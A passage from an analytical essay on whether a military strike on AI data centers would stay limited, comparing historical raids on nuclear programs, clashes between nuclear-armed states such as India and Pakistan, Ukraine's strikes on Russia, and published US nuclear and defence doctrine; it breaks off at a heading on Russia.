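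In July 2025, the previous month's U.S. strikes looked like a successful limited raid. The United States had destroyed or damaged three nuclear sites, faced harmless retaliation and stopped. By the following March, the strikes looked like the start of a larger war, so whether they count as a limited raid depends on the period considered.

Some causes of the 2026 war had little to do with Natanz or Fordow. American and Israeli officials gave shifting explanations, citing Iran's ballistic missiles, its support for armed groups in the region, its attacks on shipping, and its violent suppression of protests in January 2026. Trump said he wanted to destroy the whole missile program and cripple the navy, according to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site. He also spoke of bringing freedom to the Iranian people. Iran's missile buildup and its shooting of protesters might have led to an attack even without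 the 2025 strikes.

Even so, the two wars are hard to separate. Officials again gave the nuclear program as a reason for attacking, which they could hardly have done if the earlier strikes had solved the problem. ICIP, a Catalan peace research institute, reports that the sites bombed in 2025 were apparently hit again after February 2026. Iran's restraint may also have encouraged its enemies. Just after the 2025 strikes, CSIS's *Inside Trump’s Strike on Iran’s Nuclear Program* said that "When faced with overwhelming force, Iran backs down". A leader who believed that in 2026 would have expected a short war. But after the attackers killed the supreme leader, Iran's government was fighting for its survival and had much less reason to limit its response.

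The American raid of 22 June is best described as limited and the Israeli campaign around it as a short war, neither of which ended the conflict. Iraq's experience was similar over a longer period. American aircraft bombed Tuwaitha ten years after Israel did, in a war that began over Kuwait.

### The attacks on China that never happened

Israel was able to attack Iraq and Syria because neither could hurt it much in return. Governments have also planned raids on stronger countries but called them off.

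President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in the early 1960s he and his advisers considered air strikes and covert raids on China's nuclear sites, according to the National Security Archive's (2001) summary of *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, an article by two analysts at the Washington research institute (Burr and Richelson, 2000). American officials discussed the idea with Taiwan, whose saboteurs might have carried out the raids. Fuhrmann notes that the options included tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about action against China. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a joint attack.

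A State Department study argued against attacking China's nuclear program. It concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change what the United States could do in Asia, because China would remain much weaker than the United States even with intercontinental missiles. According to the study, the United States would still mainly face border wars and revolutionary movements, and could rely on nuclear deterrence as before. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, received the study favourably. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. China has never used the bomb in war, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

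The study is relevant to AI because it concerned the size of the shift in power, the variable that Burdette and Demelash put first in their account of preventive attack. Kennedy thought the shift would be intolerable, while the State Department thought it would be modest. An official today who shares Delaney's doubt that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent is making a judgment similar to the State Department's, but without any experience of superintelligence to draw on. The State Department had nearly twenty years of experience with nuclear weapons.

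The 1969 crisis between the Soviet Union and China is a closer parallel to the most dangerous kind of data center strike, because China already had nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river in March and clashed again in Xinjiang in August. Soviet officials began asking foreign governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials had become nervous. One official, John Holdridge, warned a Soviet diplomat that the fighting could escalate if "some junior lieutenant" made a wrong decision.

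When Chinese leaders learned of the Soviet soundings, they raised the alert level of their small nuclear force in case of a surprise attack, and by October they had left Beijing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes this as the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. Talks opened that month and ended the nuclear crisis, though the two sides took more than a decade to reach a final settlement.

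The Soviet threat could be seen as a success, since China agreed to negotiate without any attack on its nuclear sites. But the threat also helped push China towards the United States, which was a major setback for Moscow. Hints of an attack on its nuclear sites, along with the border fighting, were enough for China to put its nuclear forces on alert and move its leaders out of the capital. We don't know how China would have responded to an actual strike.

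### When governments attack and when they hold back

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, the Cornell political scientist who has since written about the race to AGI, searched for a pattern in this history. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) they collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested which conditions made this more likely, and three stood out:

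- The two states had already fought each other.
- The state with the nuclear program was highly autocratic.
- The two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past fighting. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a page in a catalogue of replications, records this result. The rerun confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the cases were well chosen and coded.

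*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) extended an earlier list of strikes on nuclear programs past 2000 and counted only two in peacetime since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. The article argued that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. In 2024 the two countries exchanged missile and air strikes, and in 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The forecast was wrong, but the attack fits its reasoning that states are more likely to strike the nuclear programs of countries they have already fought.

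The finding about retaliation is harder to accept. In his own survey, Fuhrmann writes that the United States left Chinese and North Korean sites alone partly because it thought the consequences of an attack would be too serious. In 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk a war with North Korea, but the two countries reached an agreement instead. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if she had gone ahead. The disagreement may arise partly because the 2010 study counts serious plans as well as attacks, so a plan that leaders abandoned for fear of retaliation still counts as interest in striking.

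The abandoned plans make these raids a weak precedent. The peacetime raids, such as those on Osirak and al-Kibar, stayed limited partly because leaders chose targets that could not do them much harm, so their outcomes don't show that preventive strikes are safe in general.

Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so their results provide little evidence about an American strike on China or a Chinese strike on the United States. Fuhrmann also points out that every non-nuclear state that suffered such a strike was undemocratic. A data center in Texas would be a new kind of target because it is in a nuclear-armed democracy.

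### Would a data center meet the same conditions?

The raids on Osirak and al-Kibar stayed limited under conditions that an attacker could check in advance. The location of an AI data center would mostly determine how many of those conditions it met.

| Condition | Small state with no protector | Third country hosting a major power's companies | Major power's own territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker target with no nuclear weapons | Yes | True of the host, not of the companies' home country | No |
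| One small site | Perhaps | No, the companies have other campuses | No, dozens of sites |
| Few deaths | Likely at night, unlikely at a busy building site | Same, but with foreigners among the dead | Same |
| Deniability | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| No committed patron | Yes | No | The state can retaliate by itself |

A night attack on a data center could kill fewer people than the raid on Osirak did, but the dead would be technicians and electricians, while nearly all of those killed at Osirak were soldiers.

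The number of sites affects how large an attack has to be. Israel needed only one raid each for Iraq and Syria because each country had put its program in one place. Even a single bottleneck can take several attempts. In the Second World War the Allies attacked the Norsk Hydro heavy water plant in Norway with commandos and hundreds of bombs, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water. Iran had many sites, so in 2025 Israel also attacked air defences and commanders, and more than a thousand people died. An attacker facing a country with dozens of AI campuses would be in a position like Israel's against Iran in 2025 rather than against Iraq in 1981.

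A strike on a data center would be much harder to deny than the one in Syria. Companies announce their campuses to investors, satellites photograph them, and customers notice when they go offline. Building a data center is also legal, so owners have no reason to hide one. But a government that had signed a ban like the one MIRI drafted and then built a secret cluster might prefer to say nothing about losing it, as Assad did. Sabotage that looked like an electrical fire could also let a government avoid acknowledging an attack.

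The record on patrons is more mixed than the table suggests. France had built Osirak, had nuclear weapons, and lost a citizen in the raid, yet it only condemned the attack. In 1987 Iraqi jets killed a West German official at Iran's Bushehr reactor, which a German company had begun building, and West Germany did not go to war either. These cases suggest that a major power can lose a citizen and a contract in another country without fighting back.

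These earlier strikes would give little reassurance to anyone planning to bomb an American data center in Abu Dhabi. France and West Germany were only suppliers to the programs that were attacked, and France and Israel were on friendly enough terms that neither government thought war possible. Microsoft and OpenAI are putting their own computers in the Gulf, the United States keeps troops there, and a strike could cost tens of billions of dollars. The attacker would also probably be a rival of the United States.

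Israel's raids are mostly a poor comparison for a strike on a major power's own soil. In 1969, the threat of a Soviet strike was enough for China to put its nuclear weapons on alert, though it had only a handful of warheads then, compared with more than 600 now.

### The case for the comparison

A strike on a data center would resemble these raids in some ways. In each case the attacker wanted to destroy particular equipment, not to seize land or replace a government, and could do it from the air. Destroying a data center would not require an invasion either. It would be easier than bombing Fordow, which is so deep underground that the United States used its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. An attacker could hit the site once and stop, much as the United States did in June 2025. The struck state's leaders could then choose to treat the attack as no more than the loss of a building.

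A single raid could also set a smaller country back by more than the physical damage alone if foreign suppliers refused to help it rebuild. Fuhrmann and Kreps write that France refused to go on helping Iraq's program after the raid on Osirak. Almost every country relies on imported chips for its most powerful AI systems. If a strike destroyed an illegal cluster in a country that the major powers had agreed to watch, they could stop Nvidia from selling it replacements, which might delay it for years. This works only where the suppliers side with the attacker. It would do nothing to the United States, and China is trying hard to make its own chips.

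Critics of preventive raids reply that even a raid with a narrow aim can lead to a wide war. *The Begin Doctrine*, a review of Israel's raids in Iraq and Syria by the Israeli security institute INSS, lists the slide into all-out war among the risks, particularly if the two states share a border. It adds that a less drastic solution might appear with time, as it did when Libya gave up its nuclear program by agreement. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center based on Braut-Hegghammer's research, warns that a raid can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

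A narrow aim also helps only if the other side believes in it. The United States hit three nuclear sites in June 2025, but Tehran Times' *Everything you need to know about the Iran-Israel war* said the real goal was regime change. There was some evidence for this, since within two weeks Trump had demanded that people leave Tehran, threatened Khamenei's life and talked about changing the government. A Chinese leader told that an AI campus was the only target would remember that Washington has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 to hold back its AI, and might well expect more attacks.

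## How have nuclear-armed states reacted to attacks on their territory?

Nuclear-armed states have suffered conventional attacks on their own territory several times, and none has responded with a nuclear weapon. But they have nearly always retaliated when the attacker struck deliberately and admitted it. These cases are closer than Osirak to a strike by China or the United States on the other's data centers. People who expect such a strike to lead to war regard a leading AI campus as a vital national asset, one whose loss would threaten a country's security or economy so badly that its government would fight over it.

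### India and Pakistan

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed a militant group based in Pakistan, and its jets bombed what it called the group's training camp near the Pakistani town of Balakot. The next day Pakistani jets dropped bombs near army positions in Indian-administered Kashmir without hitting them. Pakistan then shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot, while India's air defences mistakenly shot down one of their own helicopters, killing six airmen and a civilian. Pakistan returned the pilot two days later, and both governments told their voters they had won.

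*Four Days in May* (2025), a Stimson Center paper by the political scientist Christopher Clary, counts this as the first time one nuclear state used air power on another's territory. The second time was in May 2025. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam, also in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan denied involvement, and India refused its offer to join an investigation. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups, including four in Punjab, the heartland of Pakistan's army and economy. It did not strike military bases, called the strikes "non-escalatory", and says it used an army hotline to tell Pakistan that its aims were limited. Pakistan said that 40 civilians had died. India claimed to have killed over 100 terrorists, which Clary doubts because Pakistan had had two weeks to empty the buildings.

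India had carried out a short raid on a narrow set of targets, explained it, and offered to stop, which is roughly what a careful attacker would do with a data center. Pakistan fought back the same night. It claims to have shot down six Indian jets, and the Stimson Center paper finds evidence for up to four. Clary thinks the fighting could have ended there, because India had hit its targets and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that those losses would not deter India from attacking again.

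The following night Pakistan seems to have sent drones against 15 places in India, but its spokesmen denied it. In the morning India attacked air defence sites in Pakistan and described this as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistanis who believed their own government saw a second unprovoked attack. Even those who knew about the drones might have thought India's reply disproportionate, because its targets included Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, while Pakistan had targeted smaller Indian towns. Denial by Syria, the victim, had helped to keep the peace after al-Kibar, but in 2025 Pakistan denied its own retaliation, which made India's next strike look like aggression.

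The fighting was worst on the night of 9 May, when India struck at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase beside Islamabad, the capital. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at Indian bases, which it had never done before. It isn't clear who escalated first that night, since India may have intercepted a Pakistani missile before its own main strikes. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the attack on Nur Khan left "no option but to retaliate", according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. The base is just over a mile from the military body that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Clary doesn't think India was aiming at that body, but he warned that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more threatening than India intended.

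A ceasefire began on 10 May. Fewer than 200 people had died on both sides combined, more than 50 of them from shelling and gunfire across the line that divides Kashmir.

India and the United States disagree about how the conflict with Pakistan ended. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called it "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after American officials saw intelligence that alarmed them and that they have not described publicly, he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to urge restraint. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) recounts Trump's later claim that without American efforts the fighting "would have been a nuclear war". India insists that the two armies settled it themselves over the hotline. Both accounts could be true, since American pressure may have persuaded the generals to use the hotline.

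McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from both countries for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* and found that most of the escalation was deliberate. Both governments thought they could control the fighting and saw little reason for anyone to use nuclear weapons first, which made them more willing to use conventional ones. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which smaller conflicts look safer and become more common when each side is confident that nuclear war won't happen.

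The damage was also far less than anything Pakistan had called intolerable. According to The Tribune's *Pakistan steps up strategic rhetoric*, Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command, once said that Pakistan could use nuclear weapons if India occupied a large part of the country, destroyed most of its military assets, strangled its economy or stirred up widespread unrest.

The Indian and Pakistani governments both believe they won. Modi called India's conventional response to terrorist attacks the "new normal", while Kidwai says Pakistan now sets the new normals. Each government may therefore expect the other to back down sooner next time. In October 2026 another Pakistani nuclear adviser, Mazhar Jamil, warned that a future clash could escalate rapidly (Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike posture* (2026)). Jamil has a reason to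 make the next war sound frightening, because fear of it helps Pakistan deter India.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russia

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but it has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces, which matter more to Russia's survival than any data center does. In May 2024 its drones targeted two radar stations, at Armavir in southern Russia and near Orsk, 1,800 kilometres from the launch site. Both stations belong to Russia's strategic early-warning system (Acton, *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, 2024). RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* (2024) describes serious damage to the buildings housing Armavir's two radars. A government that loses such radars has less warning of a nuclear attack and less chance of recognising a false alarm.

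A Ukrainian official said Ukraine struck Russian early-warning radars to make it harder for Russia to track Ukrainian military activity in the south, according to the Washington Post report *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations*. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that American officials feared Moscow would see the strikes as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent, and that they raised this with Kyiv. Posen described this danger in his account of inadvertent escalation. Russia went on bombing Ukraine as before, and none of its raids stood out as retaliation for the radar strikes.

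Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons probably explains much of this. The radars watch for nuclear missiles, but Russian commanders had little reason to think a Ukrainian drone was the start of a nuclear attack. An American cruise missile hitting the same building would frighten them much more.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's long-range bombers with drones that its security service had hidden in trucks and launched near the airfields. Ukraine claimed to have destroyed 41 aircraft. American officials counted 11 destroyed bombers, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). Satellite images confirm 15 destroyed aircraft of all types, according to The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*. The bombers can carry nuclear missiles, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional ones at Ukraine.

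President Vladimir Putin told Trump that he would have to respond. Five days after Ukraine's attack on its bombers, Russia launched 407 drones and more than 40 missiles, 36 of them from strategic bombers, and called this retaliation. But this was about the size of the raids Russia was already making. It had launched 472 drones the night before it lost the bombers, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*. Starchak (2025) points to a slower consequence, which is that outsiders can't tell how Russia will develop its nuclear forces now that arms control is no longer working.

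Russia has also been careful about whom it punishes. In November 2024 Ukraine began firing longer-range American and British missiles into Russia. Putin responded by firing a new nuclear-capable ballistic missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia warned Washington about half an hour beforehand. Putin blamed the countries that had supplied Ukraine's missiles, but he didn't attack them.

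The campaign against oil refineries has hurt ordinary Russians more than the loss of radars and bombers. Ukrainian drones attacked 15 refineries in November 2026, and refining fell to about half of capacity in the middle of the month (Zoria, 2026, *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November*). The state oil company Rosneft limited petrol sales in six regions. Ukraine says the refineries, such as the one it attacked at Slavyansk-on-Kuban, supply Russia's armed forces (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ukraine claims strike that damaged Russian oil refinery*). The refineries are a vital asset by almost any definition, and the economic damage is far larger than anything Russia lost at Yandex.

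Russia responded in kind. Its strikes on the power grid left people in 12 Ukrainian regions without electricity on one day in early November, and Ukraine's energy ministry counted 128 attacks on energy sites in a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine hits major Russian refinery as Moscow strikes power grid* (2026). Much of this would have happened anyway, since Russia has attacked the grid every winter since 2022. Trump announced a ceasefire on energy targets in the autumn, but it never properly took hold. Ukrainian officials deny that they paused refinery attacks in October, according to Zoria's *Three Russian refineries hit since Friday handle roughly 10% of Russia's refining* (2026). By 28 November Ukraine was hitting a pipeline hub in Samara that it says handles up to half of Russia's oil exports.

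### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit China's embassy in Belgrade with guided bombs. According to *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), the attack killed three Chinese people and injured 27. An embassy is legally part of its host country's territory, so this was not an attack on Chinese territory. The bombing is therefore a better guide to a strike on an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi than to one in Texas.

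China did not use force after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Washington said the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had marked the wrong building, and President Bill Clinton apologised. Crowds in China attacked American diplomatic missions. Beijing broke off military contacts and suspended talks on joining the World Trade Organization, according to an American statement kept by the USC U.S.-China Institute. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the building, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and China paid for the damage to the American missions. By June 2000 both governments said relations had improved.

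Few people in China believed that the United States bombed their embassy in Belgrade by accident in 1999. In a 2002 survey of 28 Chinese security experts, 16 thought the bombing was intentional, though 14 of those did not suspect President Clinton, according to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*. The official explanation still helped, because Chinese leaders could accept an apology and money for a mistake without having to say that they had let a deliberate attack go unanswered. China also had few ways to hurt the United States at the time. Part of its response came years later, as the bombing prompted its military to strengthen air defences and develop cyber and anti-satellite weapons. A government that had publicly threatened to bomb a rival's AI campus couldn't plausibly claim to have hit it by accident.

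### The air strike that Kennedy did not order

In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy considered bombing them. The missiles and their crews belonged to a nuclear power but were in a third country, as an American data center in the Gulf would be. General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the raid, wanted about 250 sorties for a limited strike on the launchers alone, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Adding the air defences, and the fighters and bombers that could hit back, brought the total to 500. An attacker bombing a well-defended AI campus would also need extra sorties against its air defences and any aircraft that could hit back.

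Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, opposed the raid. He called it "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" and feared unpredictable Soviet military responses, according to the notes in Teaching American History. The president expected the Soviets to seize West Berlin in return, leaving him little choice but to use nuclear weapons. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, thought the Soviets wouldn't retaliate if the president made clear that the United States would defend Berlin.

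A paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian sets out officials' plan to contain the Soviet reaction. As the bombs fell, Khrushchev would receive a message that described the limits of the attack, stressed that the weapons were conventional, repeated the promise to defend Berlin and invited him to an urgent summit. The planners had given up on an advance warning because they could not write one that they thought anyone would believe.

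Kennedy responded to the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. On 28 October 1962, Khrushchev agreed to remove them. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey (Norris 2012, *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*).

The CIA thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were about 40,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington didn't know about. An air strike would have killed some of these troops and left the rest able to use nuclear weapons against an invasion.

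### When the struck state used force

| Attack | Did the attacker admit that it was deliberate? | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| India on Pakistan, 2019 | Yes | Air raid the next day |
| India on Pakistan, 2025 | Yes | Jets shot down within hours, then drones and missiles |
| Ukraine on Russian radars, 2024 | Only through unnamed officials | Nothing distinct from the existing bombardment |
| Ukraine on Russian bombers, 2025 | Yes | Large drone and missile raid five days later |
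| Ukraine on Russian refineries, 2026 | Yes | Strikes on Ukraine's energy system |
| United States on China's embassy, 1999 | No, it said the bombing was a mistake | Suspended talks, demands for compensation |

Leaders who do not respond to an admitted attack look weak at home and may invite another. They have more room to settle if the attacker denies the attack or calls it an accident. A striking exception is Israel, which is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons by 1991. Iraq openly fired about 40 missiles at it that year, during the Gulf War, but Israel did not retaliate because Washington asked it not to. American aircraft were already bombing Iraq every day, so Israeli leaders could tell their public that the United States was punishing Iraq.

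On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet crew in Cuba acting without approval from Moscow shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. American plans called for bombing the missile battery in reply, but President Kennedy waited, and the crisis ended the next day.

A strike on a data center in Texas or China would be deliberate and hard to deny, and no ally would already be bombing the attacker, so the struck state would have none of these excuses for holding back. Going by these cases, it would probably respond with conventional force, perhaps within hours.

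### Why the record may be too reassuring

The lack of nuclear use in past conflicts is weak evidence that the risk is low. Seven such conflicts include the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969, Iraq's missile attacks on Israel, the war between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, their exchanges in 2019 and 2025, Ukraine's attacks on Russia, and Iran's missile attacks on Israel. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all seven without one would still have been 48%. The record is consistent with a small risk per conflict, but also with a risk that no sane government would accept to delay a rival's AI by a year or two.

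The cases are also not a random sample because, as with the raids on nuclear programs, leaders called off the attacks that looked most dangerous, such as the one on Cuba.

Ukraine's attacks on Russia are a special case because Ukraine is so much weaker. Russia can retaliate every night with conventional weapons, and a nuclear attack would risk alienating China and India and bringing NATO into the war. Russia did not use nuclear weapons even when Ukrainian troops occupied part of its Kursk region in August 2024. China or the United States, by contrast, could follow a first strike with hundreds more. An attacker's strength can make the struck government more cautious, but that government would also have to decide quickly whether the first strike was the start of a larger war.

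The United States and Russia have never deliberately bombed each other's soil since both had nuclear weapons, and neither have the United States and China. The nearest case was an accident in October 1950, during the Korean War, when two American pilots lost their way and strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok. The United States admitted the mistake and offered to pay for the damage, and the Soviet Union only protested. The best evidence on deliberate strikes between nuclear powers comes from India and Pakistan, but India's targets were militant compounds, radars and airfields, worth far less than a $38 billion data center campus.

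### Did nuclear weapons limit the fighting, or did luck and mediators?

Those who credit nuclear weapons with limiting wars can point to recent restraint. In 2025 Indian and Pakistani pilots stayed in their own airspace, and neither army tried to seize land. Russia has not bombed the bases in Poland through which Western weapons reach Ukraine. Recent research also suggests that nuclear threats are hard to carry out. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (Kim and Martín, 2021) lists the obstacles: the enemy can retaliate in kind, conventional weapons can usually do the job, and leaders are averse to using nuclear weapons. If this is right, an exchange of strikes over data centers would be violent but stop well short of catastrophe.

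The same confidence could make the exchange more likely, as McClafferty's interviews suggest it did in South Asia. Some of the restraint was also luck. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Nobody died, relations were fairly quiet, and Pakistan accepted that it was probably a mistake, though it demanded an inquiry. If the missile had landed on the night of 9 May 2025, it would have looked like part of the attack. According to some of those aboard, a Soviet submarine captain harassed by American warships considered firing a nuclear torpedo on the day the spy plane was shot down in 1962, until another officer talked him out of it.

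The timing of the 2025 crisis also counts against relying on nuclear weapons alone to limit a conflict. India's targets moved from militant compounds to radars to Nur Khan, an airbase near Pakistan's nuclear planners, whereas a firm nuclear limit should have made both sides more careful as they approached each other's nuclear forces. The fighting stopped only after Washington intervened. But it did stop within a day of the strike on Nur Khan, as one would also expect if leaders in both capitals had suddenly become frightened. Neither government has published enough about those hours to establish whether fear of nuclear war ended the fighting.

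If mediation did much to end the fighting between India and Pakistan, a war between the United States and China would be harder to stop. Washington could press India and Pakistan at once because both wanted its goodwill, but no outside power has similar influence over both Washington and Beijing. Kennedy and Khrushchev resolved the Cuban missile crisis largely without a mediator, but each had missiles near the other's territory that he could offer to remove, they had almost two weeks, and the United States had not bombed Soviet troops.

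## What do the major powers say they would do in return?

No major power has published a rule for how it would respond if another state bombed one of its AI data centers. Few current doctrines, the official statements of when a government expects to use force, mention AI. The doctrines of the United States and Russia allow a nuclear response to some conventional attacks, though the loss of one data center would probably not meet their conditions. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. None of the three rules out responding with conventional missiles.

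### When the United States might use nuclear weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) sets out current American policy. The United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". These "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or its partners. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new formal review and thought this policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026).

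The Obama administration's 2010 review had also limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances, but did not include the two sentences about non-nuclear attacks. NTI, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, calls that addition unprecedented. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defense secretary, called it "stabilizing", according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). He presumably meant that an enemy who fears a nuclear reply is less likely to attack. At the time, Air & Space Forces Magazine interpreted the wording as covering a crippling cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid.

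A strike on Colossus 2 would be an attack on infrastructure, but it would be harder to call it a "significant" strategic attack, since it might kill one person and not cut power to Memphis. An American president would also have many conventional ways to retaliate. But the long campaign needed to delay American AI by years would fit the Pentagon's 2018 description much better. That description includes attacks on partners, so it could also cover a campus in Abu Dhabi.

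In the same review, the Pentagon promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their nonproliferation commitments. It reserved the right to change that promise if non-nuclear strategic attacks became more dangerous. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so the promise doesn't apply to them.

US nuclear plans are changing, though officials say the public policy will stay the same. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that a review will recommend more "limited options" for nuclear war, which probably means more types of short-range, lower-yield weapons. Colby told a conference in August that the Pentagon would not release the review, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Liang also mentions a 2022 report in which Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on China's defence industry as well as its troops.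 The same reasoning would apply to AI campuses if American planners came to regard them as part of that industry, though nothing public shows that they do.

### Where American officials mention data centers

The Pentagon's 34-page National Defense Strategy of January 2026 mentions AI once, as a technology for factories, according to Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS, quoted in DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026). In it the Pentagon promises better cyber defences for "certain civilian targets" without listing them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, complains that only a handful of sentences deal with nuclear deterrence. One of those sentences commits the Pentagon to "escalation management", a phrase that was not in the 2018 review, as CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization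 and Arms Control* points out.

Defence plans may neglect AI simply because they change slowly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, argues that the United States designed its defences before capable AI existed, and that those defences can't preserve national security by themselves.

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which the White House published in March, lists data centers as critical infrastructure alongside the energy grid, water utilities and hospitals. It promises to secure "the AI technology stack—including our data centers" and says the government will not confine its responses "to the 'cyber' realm". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads this as a willingness to use diplomatic, economic and even military tools. The strategy addresses cyberattacks, but a government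 prepared to use force over a cyberattack on a data center would be unlikely to do less after a missile strike.

Most of the practical measures are modest. In January 2026 a Pentagon task force issued a three-page guide to protecting critical infrastructure from drones with netting, concrete walls, decoys and wider patrols, according to SlashGear's *Camo, Nets & More* (2026). Nets might stop a small drone but would not stop a cruise missile. In October the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies protect essential services, published a strategy that includes work on securing "superintelligence and quantum computing", according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026).

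The strongest official claim about a data center's military value comes from a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power SpaceXAI's Colossus data centers. Opponents of the turbines asked a court to restrict the sites, and the Trump administration tried to intervene on the company's side. In a sworn declaration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, called the company's ability to run data centers at scale "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production", according to On Line Opinion's *Grok AI and the new era of AI-enabled warfare*, an Australian commentary. Stanley said that the company's Grok model supports Maven, the software American forces used to help choose targets in Iran, and that disrupting Colossus could impair the Pentagon. He had reason to stress the site's importance because he was trying to keep the turbines running, but a president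 could cite his declaration to justify retaliating for a strike on Colossus.

### What the United States has promised the Gulf states

American promises to defend Gulf countries vary widely, and Qatar has the firmest one. After Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha in September 2025, Trump signed an executive order that commits the United States to treat an armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to American peace and security. He promised to respond with lawful measures, including military ones if necessary. A large data center could plausibly count as critical infrastructure. But the order is not a treaty, so a later president could cancel it with a signature.

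Bahrain, where Iran damaged Amazon's sites, has a 2023 agreement with the United States that requires officials from both countries to meet immediately after an attack and decide what to do. Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Washington in November 2025, but neither government has published a binding pledge to fight for the other. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and G42 are building the region's largest AI campus, is a "major defense partner" of the United States, a status that involves military cooperation but no public promise of protection.

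According to a summary by the security company SOCRadar, the Pentagon's 2026 strategy gives Israel and the Gulf states the lead against Iran, with the United States able to act directly if needed. American forces are stationed in all four Gulf countries. If a missile aimed at a data center campus killed American soldiers at a nearby base, Washington would treat it as an attack on the United States, regardless of what it had promised the host country.

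### Russia

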